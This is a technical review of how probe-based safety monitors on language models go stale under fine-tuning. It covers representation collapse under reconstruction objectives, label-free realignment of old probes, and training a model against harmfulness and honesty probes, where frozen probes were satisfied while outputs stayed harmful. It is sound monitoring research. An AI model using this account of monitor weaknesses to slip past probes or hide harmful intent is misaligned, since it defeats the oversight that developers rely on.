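Because the verbalizer samples its words, a training step treats the reconstruction $\hat h$ as fixed. This acts as a stop-gradient, but on the opposite side of the comparison from the one used in computer vision to prevent collapse, so the pull does not include that remedy.

The one-component example makes this visible. Suppose the explanation now conveys $u$ imperfectly, and the reader returns $\hat u = ru$ with $r$ between 0 and 1. If the gradient flowed through everything, the derivative of the squared difference would have two parts:

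$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}(u-\hat u)^2 = \underbrace{2(1-r)\,u}_{u\text{ moves toward }\hat u} \;-\; \underbrace{2r(1-r)\,u}_{\hat u\text{ moves toward }u}.$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the left part of the derivative shrinks $u$ and the right part enlarges it. Chen and He's stop-gradient removes the part that moves the target toward the prediction. With sampled words, the pull instead removes the part that moves the prediction toward the target, which leaves only the part that shrinks $u$.

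In this simple model, with $a = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and a reader that returns 90% of the component, the class averages would settle at ±0.91 if the gradient flowed through both sides. If the reconstruction were instead held fixed at each step and recomputed afterwards, they would settle at ±0.50, which halves the signal. Dingeto doesn't say how his pull handled gradients and reports no run that varied this.

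Another common remedy is to penalise low variance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Re-JEPA*, who train a network on recordings of muscle activity to track hand movements, include a term of the form

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p_j) + 10^{-4}}\right)$$

for each entry $p_j$ of the network's predictions. The term costs almost 1 when an entry is constant and nothing once its standard deviation is about 1. A companion term penalises correlations between entries, so that they don't all carry the same signal. Together the two terms rule out a constant output if their weight is high enough.

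They would be less effective at preserving a particular fact, which can disappear while the activation still varies a lot in other ways. In the one-component example, a variance term could double $u$ to restore its spread, but this would also double the noise, so the AUC would stay at 0.60.

In the computer vision experiments, the matching loss is the whole objective, so the representation can collapse completely. A language model whose activations are pulled toward their reconstructions must still predict text, which keeps those activations from becoming constant wherever its predictions depend on them. The expected damage is therefore selective, which makes it harder to notice.

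### Networks trained to predict their own activations

Before the work on natural-language autoencoders, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks on a closely related objective and presented the effect as an advantage. Their interest came from psychology, where researchers have proposed that the brain builds simplified models of its own attention. They gave small classifiers extra outputs that had to predict the activations of the network's own hidden layers. The loss was

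$$w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ the $n$ true activations, $\hat a$ the prediction, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the balance. As Premakumar and colleagues point out, both $\hat a$ and $a$ depend on the network's weights. Training can improve the prediction or make the activations easier to predict.

Each variant was trained ten times on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews. Networks with the extra self-prediction task had a narrower distribution of final-layer weights and a lower local learning coefficient, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. Giving self-prediction more weight in the loss usually made the networks simpler still. Accuracy usually changed little, and on film reviews it rose slightly. On the digits, the two smallest networks stopped learning the main task when self-prediction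 had a weight of 20 or 50.

Premakumar and colleagues interpret the result as self-regularisation, in which a network becomes simpler so that it can model itself. This may also make it easier for others to predict. The same pressure could discard information from the hidden layers, but they fitted no probes, and unchanged accuracy on ten digits doesn't show whether those layers still encode, for example, the slant of the handwriting. Uniform shrinkage of the activations doesn't explain their result well, because a network with smaller activations would need larger weights in its final layer to keep the same confidence, and they found smaller ones.

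*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) later proposed training a network to predict the consequences of an intervention on its own structure, instead of predicting its current state. Those consequences still depend on the network's weights. If training can change the consequences, it could again lower the error by making them easier to predict.

### Why ordinary autoencoders keep their information

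Autoencoders have always trained on reconstruction error, and they don't usually erase what they encode. If reconstruction destroyed information, they should be useless. The answer lies in what the training is free to change. An ordinary autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ solves the problem on the left, and a reconstruction pull solves the one on the right:

$$\min_{E,\,D}\ \mathbb E\lVert x - D(E(x))\rVert^2, \qquad\qquad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E\lVert h_\theta(x) - R(V(h_\theta(x)))\rVert^2.$$

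On the left, $x$ is data, so changing the network doesn't alter it. If the encoder maps every image to the same code, the decoder gives the same output for all of them, and the error is at least the spread of the images around their average. On the right, the target changes with $\theta$. If every activation becomes the same vector, a reconstructor that returns this vector has no error. Ordinary training of a natural-language autoencoder also uses the expression on the right, but it keeps $\theta$ fixed, so the activations are data and can't shrink.

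Yang and colleagues turn the point about fixed data into a measurable bound. Their network sees a muscle recording with some stretches hidden. It has to predict how a slowly updated copy of itself would represent the hidden stretches, which is a self-generated target. It also has to reconstruct the amplitudes and phases of the hidden signal, which are facts about the recording. Suppose the representation has collapsed completely, so that it no longer varies with the recording. The decoder must then give the same amplitude for every recording with the same hidden positions. If the true values in two recordings are 1 and 3, any single guess misses them by at least 1 on average. More generally, for their loss function $\rho$ and two independent recordings with amplitudes $a$ and $a'$, the expected loss of a collapsed network can't be lower than

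$$\mathcal B = \mathbb E\left[\rho\left(\tfrac{a-a'}{2}\right)\right].$$

A network whose loss is below $\mathcal B$ has therefore not collapsed completely. A reconstruction pull sets no such lower limit on the loss of a collapsed network, because the two values move together as the activations shrink, and $\mathcal B$ goes to zero with them.

The proof assumes that the decoder gets information about the recording only through the representation. It rules out only complete collapse, so the representation could still lose particular details. Yang and colleagues haven't yet measured the two sides of the inequality on their own network.

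Yang and colleagues' comparison of training objectives gives some indirect evidence about collapse. With the encoder fixed, a small transformer trained on its outputs identified the type of hand movement 37% of the time when pretraining had included signal reconstruction, and 28% when it had used only self-generated targets. If the encoder had collapsed completely, the transformer could only have guessed among the many types of movement, so the 28% suggests that self-generated targets preserved some of this information, though less of it was available than with reconstruction. Yang and colleagues caution that they haven't fully verified that the two versions had the same training budget and auxiliary losses.

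A counting experiment shows more directly which distinctions an external target preserves. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on images of zero to eight objects. A second network took the encoded image and an action, adding or removing an object, and predicted the encoding of the next image, with no stop-gradient. They report, citing earlier work, that training on this prediction loss alone collapses the encodings of all images into a single compact cluster. To prevent this, they added a head that predicted a reward of 1 for one particular count and 0 for all others.

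Yu and colleagues found nine clusters, one for each count, as their theorem predicts, although the reward has only two values. Suppose the rewarded count is five. Neither an image with seven objects nor one with eight gives a reward now, but after two removals the first does. If the encoder gave them the same vector, the networks would predict the same rewards for both after any sequence of actions, so their prediction after two removals would be wrong for one of the images. Training on the reward alone, without predicting the next encoding, separated the counts only roughly, into about three groups.

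The encoder kept the number of objects and lost almost everything else. A decoder trained on its output could not recover their shape, colour or position. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 random linear functions of the image, the encoder kept the positions and some of the colour and shape information. Training on an external target thus preserves the distinctions needed to predict it, but others may be lost. The theorem holds only when both losses reach zero, and the published plots show the clusters when they were most compact during training. At other times, some spread into large blobs.

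### When an external target is not enough

Even with an external target, training can start or get stuck at a collapsed solution. Yang and colleagues give a minimal example. The input $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the representation is $z = \theta v$, and the output $wz$ should equal $v$. With $\theta = w = 1$ the error is zero. With $\theta = w = 0$ the representation is constant and the error is large, but the gradient is also zero because changing either weight has no effect while the other is zero. In practice random starting weights avoid this exact point, but the example shows that a bound on the best solution doesn't guarantee that training will reach that solution.

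Posterior collapse in variational autoencoders is a more serious failure, because there a collapsed code can be a best solution. A variational autoencoder encodes each data point $x$ as a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes $z$ and maximises

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The left term rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$, which is external data. The KL term penalizes codes whose distribution differs from a fixed prior $p(z)$. Averaged over the data, this penalty is at least the mutual information between $x$ and $z$, so the minimum penalty rises as the code carries more information about $x$.

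Whether using the code raises the objective depends on how well the decoder can predict the text without it. Many text decoders predict each word from the words before it, as a language model does. Suppose such a decoder already gives every text its correct probability without using the code. The code can then improve the average log-probability by at most the mutual information between $x$ and $z$, which is no more than the objective's average penalty on the code. Using the code therefore can't raise the objective, and any inefficiency in the code lowers it. The objective is then at its maximum when $q(z \mid x)$ equals the prior for every text, so that the code contains no information about the text.

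The trade-off resembles the one in the one-component example. The KL term corresponds to the pull, and the decoder's dependence on the code corresponds to $a$. If that dependence is zero, an external target doesn't protect the code.

A language model can also bypass the tap through attention. The next word in a text is external data too, but if the model can attend to the place where the story first mentions the compass, it can predict that word without a copy at the tap. An auxiliary head reads only the activation at the tap, so it can predict an outside fact only if the activation contains it.

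## How a fixed probe goes stale while the information survives

A frozen probe has a fixed direction and offset. Further training can rotate the activations so that the content lies along another direction, or shift them all by the same amount. The old probe's scores then become inaccurate, although a new probe trained on the changed activations would be as accurate as before.

### What the old direction has to become

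Suppose that training changes every activation in the same way, by an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$:

$$h' = Ah + c.$$

Real training is less tidy, but the experiments below suggest that this is often a good approximation. The change destroys nothing, because $h = A^{-1}(h' - c)$ gives the old activation back. Putting this expression into the old score $w \cdot h + b$ yields a probe for the new activations:

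$$w \cdot A^{-1}(h' - c) + b \;=\; (A^{-\top}w)\cdot h' \;+\; \left(b - (A^{-\top}w)\cdot c\right).$$

The direction must therefore become $w' = A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose, and the offset must become $b' = b - w' \cdot c$. Rotation and shrinkage are special cases.

A frozen probe keeps $w$ and $b$. Its scores on the new activations equal those that a probe with direction $A^\top w$ and offset $w \cdot c + b$ would give on the old activations. How badly it fails depends on how much of the information it is meant to detect lies along $A^\top w$ in the old activations.

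In an invented example, harmful prompts average +1 along a unit direction $w$ and benign ones average −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. The alarm threshold is 0. Rotating the content away from $w$ by an angle $\alpha$ multiplies both averages along $w$ by $\cos\alpha$ but leaves the noise unchanged, so the AUC is $\Phi(\sqrt2\cos\alpha/0.5)$.

| Change to the activations | AUC of the frozen probe | Recall at the old threshold | False alarms at the old threshold | Recall with the threshold reset to 1% false alarms |
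|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 98% | 2% | 95% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.993 | 96% | 4% | 87% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Shift of −2 along $w$ | 0.998 | 2% | almost 0% | 95% |

Resetting the threshold corrects the shift but not a rotation. After a 60° rotation, the AUC still looks good at 0.92, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the monitor catches 37% of harmful prompts, down from 95%.

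In a space with many dimensions, a random rotation almost always leaves a direction nearly perpendicular to its original orientation. With 256 dimensions, the cosine between the two typically has a magnitude around $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$, which in this example gives an AUC of about 0.43 or 0.57, depending on the cosine's sign. A probe trained on one network would therefore perform close to chance on another that encodes the same content along unrelated axes.

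### Mapping new activations back

Researchers can estimate the change without labels if they still have the old model. They run both versions on the same texts, pair up the activations, and find the matrix $M$ and vector $m$ that best carry the new ones back:

$$\min_{M,\,m}\ \sum_i \lVert M h'_i + m - h_i \rVert^2.$$

In the ideal case, $M = A^{-1}$ and $m = -A^{-1}c$. The fit uses no labels, so the map can't learn the probe's task.

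Dingeto used an affine map to separate drift from the collapse he had found under the reconstruction pull. Probes that matched a model at one point in its training fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. Probes moved between models with different random seeds recovered nothing in all six pairs. In each of these nine cases, fitting the map on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored accuracy to the level of a probe fitted directly on the model being tested.

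He also tried weaker maps on three of the nine cases to see how the activations had changed. The pure rotation that brought the paired activations closest together (the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem) recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can alter the activations along only one or four directions, recovered almost nothing. A non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly everything. Training had therefore stretched or sheared the activations as well as rotating them, and had done so in dozens of directions.

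The three seeds suggest that Dingeto used his small story models for this test, although he doesn't name the model. If he did, the map would have been easy to fit. With 256-dimensional activations, each output coordinate has 257 unknowns and 7,000 examples to fit them. The stories contain only 2,880 combinations of name, place and object before the tap, so the examples would have covered most of the variation in the activations. Ordinary text is far more varied, and wider activations add unknowns to the map.

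### Frozen safety monitors after routine updates

Duan studied the same failure in two models that people use, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under changes that companies routinely make after release. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it less expensive to run. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to them, here of rank 16. Engineers can keep the correction as a separate adapter or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains the correction on top of a quantized model. The benchmark covered five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and removing personal information), the same three adapters merged, and one QLoRA adapter for safety.

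Four sets of probes served as monitors, each fitted on at most 1,000 prompts:

- The harmfulness monitor separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.
- The high-stakes monitor separates synthetic prompts about serious situations from matched prompts about minor ones.
- The privacy monitor detects personal information.
- The refusal-compliance monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.

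All the monitors read the last token of the prompt, at six layers, and Duan fitted five probes on different subsamples for each layer. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample is one cell. Three kinds of quantized checkpoint weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. Before the full run, Duan defined two kinds of failure: a large drop, where AUC falls by at least 0.05, and an unusable probe, where AUC ends below 0.70.

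| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

For quantization, the range gives the medians of three groups of methods. The split between quantization and fine-tuning held in both models and at every threshold for a large drop between 0.03 and 0.07. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not and can therefore move the representation. Merging an adapter gave practically the same results as serving it separately, so the drops come from the weight change itself. QLoRA looks worst, but all its results come from safety fine-tuning, whereas the LoRA figures average over three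 tasks, so the choice of task may account for part of the gap.

The number of cells overstates the independent evidence. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight fine-tuned models, because each LoRA adapter counts twice, and many cells differ only in the layer or the subsample used to fit the probe. The published confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, is too narrow because it treats all these cells as independent. As a partial check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three different seeds, and the median drops differed by at most 0.024.

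The monitors differed as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% | 0% |

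These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include the quantized models, which had only 16 large drops in the whole benchmark. Even if all 16 were in privacy probes, at least 82% of the privacy cells after fine-tuning had a large drop, and about 43% were unusable. The recall column shows the same pattern as the 60° rotation. The harmfulness monitor lost only 0.024 in median AUC, but its median loss of recall at 1% false alarms was ten percentage points.

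The privacy monitor appears fragile partly because its AUC was low to begin with. AUC is compressed near 1, so the same proportional loss of separation between the classes lowers a good probe's AUC less. If drift reduced the separation by a quarter, a probe at 0.993 would lose 0.026 and a probe at 0.848 would lose 0.068, and only the weaker probe's loss would count as a large drop. Converting the median AUCs in the table into separation gives losses of roughly 31% for privacy, 12% for harmfulness and high-stakes, and 8% for refusal-compliance. Privacy still loses the most, but by a smaller factor than the count of large drops suggests.

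Duan suggests two causes. Personal information may lie along directions in which activations vary little, which fine-tuning can easily displace, and some of the adapters were trained specifically on text containing it. The second cause can't be the main one, because in a later test with three adapters, privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under every adapter, including those meant for safety. Safety fine-tuning also left the refusal-compliance probes nearly intact, even though it retrains refusals. The behaviour targeted by training is evidently a poor guide to which probe will fail.

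### Repair without labels

Refitting the probes with labels recovered nearly all the lost performance. Duan then tested how little effort it would take to repair the old probes. The options, from least to most effort, were a label-free map, recalibrated scores, a small new classifier and full retraining, and Duan assigned each cell the one that worked with the least effort. Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair. The label-free map repaired the other 111, so the test doesn't show how the other options would have compared.

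The criterion for success was lenient, because a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, and about 69% of the probes with large drops in the main benchmark had never fallen below 0.70. The scores are better evidence. Realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model, and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. These scores may be slightly inflated because they are the best label-free results for each adapter, but they show little remaining loss that collapse could explain.

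Duan fitted the maps on prompts that were not in the test and added two controls. In one, he replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. In the other, he fitted the map on shuffled pairs, so that a new activation from one prompt had to match an old activation from another. Both made the probes much worse. The random rotation shows that an arbitrary change of coordinates is not enough. Shuffling is a weaker control, because a least-squares map fitted on unrelated pairs sends every activation close to the overall average and will almost certainly fail. A comparison with the best pure rotation, as in Dingeto's test, would have shown whether fine-tuning also stretches the activations of larger models.

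### Predicting which monitors will fail

A company with many monitors may want to know which ones to recheck before running any of them on the updated model. Duan trained standard regression models to predict the change in AUC from facts available in advance, including the monitor, the layer, the kind of update, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two class averages. For comparison, he used lookup tables of past averages, such as the mean drop for a given update at a given layer. He scored the predictions by Spearman's correlation between predicted and actual drops, which is 1 when the predictor ranks all cells correctly and 0 when its ranking is no better than random.

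| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The learned predictor exceeded Duan's preset margin of 0.05 in three of the four tests, but fell short when ranking cells for a model that was not in its training data. When 30% of the cells could be rechecked, choosing them by the predictor's ranking identified as much as 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Adding geometric measures to the basic facts about the update and monitor helped more than adding any other input, though the gain was small (from 0.681 to 0.703).

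The learned predictor's largest margin over the lookup table, in the test that leaves out a family of updates, may be partly an artefact. When LoRA is left out, merged LoRA stays in the training data, and the two produce almost identical failures. The predictor receives the purpose of the fine-tuning as an input and can apply what it learned from merged LoRA. The lookup table has no entries for the left-out family, so it has to use broader averages. A fairer test would leave out LoRA and merged LoRA together.

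### Why the damage differs so much between the studies

Dingeto's probes fell to near chance, while the median loss in Duan's LoRA cells was about 0.04 in AUC. Some of the gap may arise because Dingeto reports accuracy, which depends on the offsets, unlike the AUC that Duan reports. In the invented example, the shift of −2 reduces accuracy on a balanced test to 51%, near chance, but leaves AUC unchanged. Story probes also choose among as many as 20 names, which leaves more room for error than a choice between two classes.

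The size of the update probably matters more. Dingeto trained all the weights of a small network soon after random initialization. His other story runs lasted 3,000 steps, so 1,500 more would be a substantial share of such a model's training. Duan added rank-16 corrections to extensively trained models. His results also have a long tail that the median doesn't show, since many privacy probes became unusable while most refusal-compliance probes hardly changed. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

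*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the amount of training and the learning rate should matter. Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but internally they still treated a deleted rule as equivalent to the permitted rules with the same meaning. This changed only after orders of magnitude more training.

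The two changes responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$. The Adam optimiser makes steps of roughly size $\eta$ whatever the size of the gradient. If successive steps point the same way, a weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their signs fluctuate at random, it travels only about $\eta\sqrt t$. Reaching a given distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t \approx \frac{D}{\eta}\quad\text{(steady push)}, \qquad\qquad t \approx \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}\quad\text{(accumulated noise)}.$$

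If the learning rate is ten times lower, a steady push takes ten times as long to produce the same change, and accumulated noise takes a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.0003. The time the output took to change scaled as expected for a steady push, while the time the representation took scaled as expected for noise. When they altered the loss so that it stopped pushing against rules the model had already suppressed, the representation changed on the same schedule as before. A penalty that pulled the weights toward their pretrained values delayed the change in representation and could prevent it.

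On this account, a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate should disturb representations much less than a long run at a high one. LoRA may restrain drift for a related reason, since it leaves the original weights unchanged. The account fits the contrast between Duan and Dingeto, but it doesn't establish the cause. Luo and colleagues mostly studied small models, and in code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters they found the two timescales only in limited cases. The late stage of their experiments also involved more than drift. The models predicted worse from contexts containing the deleted rules, and in a version with English and French text, a model fine-tuned only on English became much slower to relearn French. A probe for content that the new training data never uses may therefore go stale early, and the content itself may be lost much later.

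### The position of the tap

Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Laubrock's comparison of base and post-trained models suggests that this is an unstable position for a probe. For each model, he trained probes for human or AI authorship on each version and tested them on the other. He standardised each version's activations separately, which removes shifts and changes of scale along each coordinate, so any remaining drop in performance came from a change in direction.

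His measure, $d'$, is the distance between the two classes in units of their spread. In the invented example, it is 4 before any rotation and 2 after the 60° rotation. For activations averaged over the tokens of the text itself, transferring a probe lowered $d'$ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, the loss grew toward the later layers and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

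On the newspaper and textbook passages, most of the text probes had already reached the highest $d'$ that the number of texts allowed, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. The short chat messages are more informative because probes there scored below that maximum, and the largest loss for any model was 0.16. Drift does not explain all of the losses at the answer position. In four of the six model families, fresh probes there also did worse on at least one kind of text after post-training. The largest drop was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries.

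A monitor that reads the prompt's tokens might therefore need repair less often than one that reads the answer position. In Duan's small comparison of 12 cells, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. The idea remains a conjecture for safety monitors, because authorship is recognisable from word frequencies alone, and a model may keep representing vocabulary in the same way even when much else changes. A monitor for what the model intends to do may also have to read the answer position, because the intention may form only after the model has read the whole prompt.

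### Features that fire in new contexts

Fine-tuning can also leave a direction where it was but change what the model uses it for. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, allowing 100 active features per token. They then applied the dictionaries to the chat versions of the same models.

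The old dictionaries still reconstructed the activations fairly well. The share of variance they failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by a further 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. An easy explanation would be that the activations had barely moved. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions on the same texts and selected the tokens whose activations differed most, with a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For them, they compared the sets of active features:

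$$\text{intersection ratio} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features each, the two versions therefore shared about 18 to 67. The dictionary still described the chat activation, with an error only 0.3 to 0.7 times the chat activation's squared distance from the base activation, but it used largely different features. The filter kept only the tokens that had changed most, so these figures exaggerate the change at a typical token.

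The researchers traced one behaviour in detail, the refusal of harmful requests by the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. They used the chat model's 64 features to approximate the direction known to control refusals. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing an approximation built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. The chat-based approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true direction, so its features account for much of the mechanism but probably not all of it.

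A good reconstruction score on the new model is only weak evidence that feature labels written for the base model still apply. The score can stay high even when a feature starts responding to harmful requests that previously left it inactive, which would make its label out of date. Refitting a probe wouldn't fix this, because the feature's direction hasn't moved. Someone would have to look again at the texts that activate the feature.

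### Wrong answers with high confidence

A stale probe can still look confident. Probes trained with the logistic loss turn a score into a probability, and in the invented example a well-calibrated probe would assign log-odds of $8s$ to a score of $s$. After a rotation by 90°, the scores contain no information about the class, but they still spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the probe's predictions then have a confidence above 94%, although they are no better than chance. After the shift of −2, the typical harmful prompt scores −1, the probe classifies it as benign with 99.97% confidence, and the probe's average confidence is higher than before the shift.

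Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report such a failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxic-comment classifier on embeddings (final-token vectors) from two Qwen models, scaled to length 1, and simulated model updates by perturbing the embeddings. The AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so someone monitoring it could easily have missed the failure.

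Their headline is that a disturbance of about 1° is enough, and this figure is wrong for their main experiment. They added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$ to each coordinate and then scaled the vector back to length 1. In $d$ dimensions the noise has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and points almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by an angle $\alpha$ with

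$$\tan\alpha \approx \sigma\sqrt d.$$

At $\sigma = 0.02$, $\sigma\sqrt d$ is 0.60 for 896 dimensions and 0.64 for 1,024, and the angle is 31° to 33°. At $\sigma = 0.028$, where the measured AUC was 0.4975, the angle is 40° to 42°. Rescaling afterwards changes the vector's length but not its angle. An angle near 1° is correct only for a variant that moved every embedding by a vector of total length 0.02.

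Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score, so it should leave the AUC almost unchanged, apart from a slight effect of the rescaling. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report an AUC of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 for every type of disturbance at full strength, including this one. Their description of the experiment doesn't explain how a common shift could have changed the AUC so much.

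The random noise is also a poor imitation of a model update. Sahoo and colleagues' analysis treats it as independent for each text, so no map could remove it, and even a fresh probe would have a weaker signal. Real fine-tuning moved activations in ways that Duan could largely undo with one map per layer. Sahoo and colleagues caution that their noise may not resemble the changes from actual updates. Their experiment supports the narrower point that a classifier's confidence can stay high after it has lost its accuracy.

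They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate, by about 20% on one measure. The base model in that comparison has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one has 4 billion, so the difference could equally be due to size.

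## What happens when a model is trained against a probe

The fine-tuning in Duan's benchmark made safety probes stale as a side effect, since the loss did not include a probe score. A probe penalty adds a gradient that directly lowers the probe's score. Both kinds of training can make a frozen probe fail, and the drop in accuracy looks the same.

### The run without the penalty

To separate the two causes, researchers need a control: a second copy of the model, trained on the same data with the same settings but without the penalty. Let $A_0$ be the frozen probe's AUC before training, $A_{\text{pen}}$ its AUC after training with the penalty, and $A_{\text{ctl}}$ its AUC on the control copy. Then

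$$A_0 - A_{\text{pen}} = \underbrace{(A_0 - A_{\text{ctl}})}_{\text{happens anyway}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{ctl}} - A_{\text{pen}})}_{\text{added by the penalty}}.$$

Suppose the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.70 under the penalty. If it falls to 0.90 on the control copy, the penalty accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25 drop. If it falls to 0.72 on the control copy, nearly all of the drop would have happened without the penalty. Training fresh probes on both copies shows whether either has also lost information.

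The most likely kind of evasion is a shift that lowers every score by the same amount, which reduces the penalty but leaves AUC unchanged. The comparison should therefore also include the average score and the recall at the old threshold.

The direction of the average shift is another clue to whether the probe penalty caused it. The penalty pushes activations along $-w$, while a shift unrelated to the probe would usually be almost perpendicular to $w$. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so researchers should compare the shift with that in the control copy.

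### Fifty steps against a harmfulness probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026, used probes as the only alignment signal. To test whether a probe could make a compliant model safe, the researchers chose two models that answer harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, which removes the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developers gave no moderation mechanism.

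They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels, and gave every token the label of its answer. At each training step, the model wrote answers of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight benign prompts. These answers were on-policy, meaning that the current model wrote them. The training loss was the probe penalty described earlier, a hinge loss on scores above −1, plus its KL term. The probe scored the answer tokens at layer 19, and the gradient passed through it into a LoRA adapter. Training lasted 50 steps, so the model wrote at most 800 answers.

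The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe:

- A frozen probe kept its initial weights throughout.
- A continuously updated probe resumed fitting from its current weights after every step of the model.
- A retrained probe started from scratch after every step.

Each refit used the same labelled BeaverTails answers, run through the current model. The researchers also tried a stronger detector, which they call a polytope. It consists of 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activation and flags a token if any probe fires.

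With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models stayed harmful. StrongREJECT scores how much an answer helps with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. On 100 JailbreakBench prompts, the score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of frozen probe. The researchers selected the least harmful checkpoint from each run that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. The table gives these checkpoints' StrongREJECT scores on 40 other harmful prompts.

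| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, polytope | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, polytope | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The gap between frozen and refitted probes is far too large to be noise. Differences among the refitted probes are less reliable. In a separate test of resistance to abliteration, some starting scores for the same checkpoints on the same 40 prompts differ from those above by up to 0.16. The polytope's advantage on Llama also reverses when the probes start from scratch each time.

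In the honesty experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against continuously updated probes at 16 layers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes, 0.70 with nonlinear polytopes and 0.75 with linear polytopes. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each share has a standard error of about 0.05 and the researchers used the same 100 prompts to pick the most honest of 24 to 30 checkpoints. They report no frozen-probe run for honesty, so the evidence for a difference between frozen and updated probes comes from the harmfulness experiments.

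### Why a frozen probe is easy to satisfy

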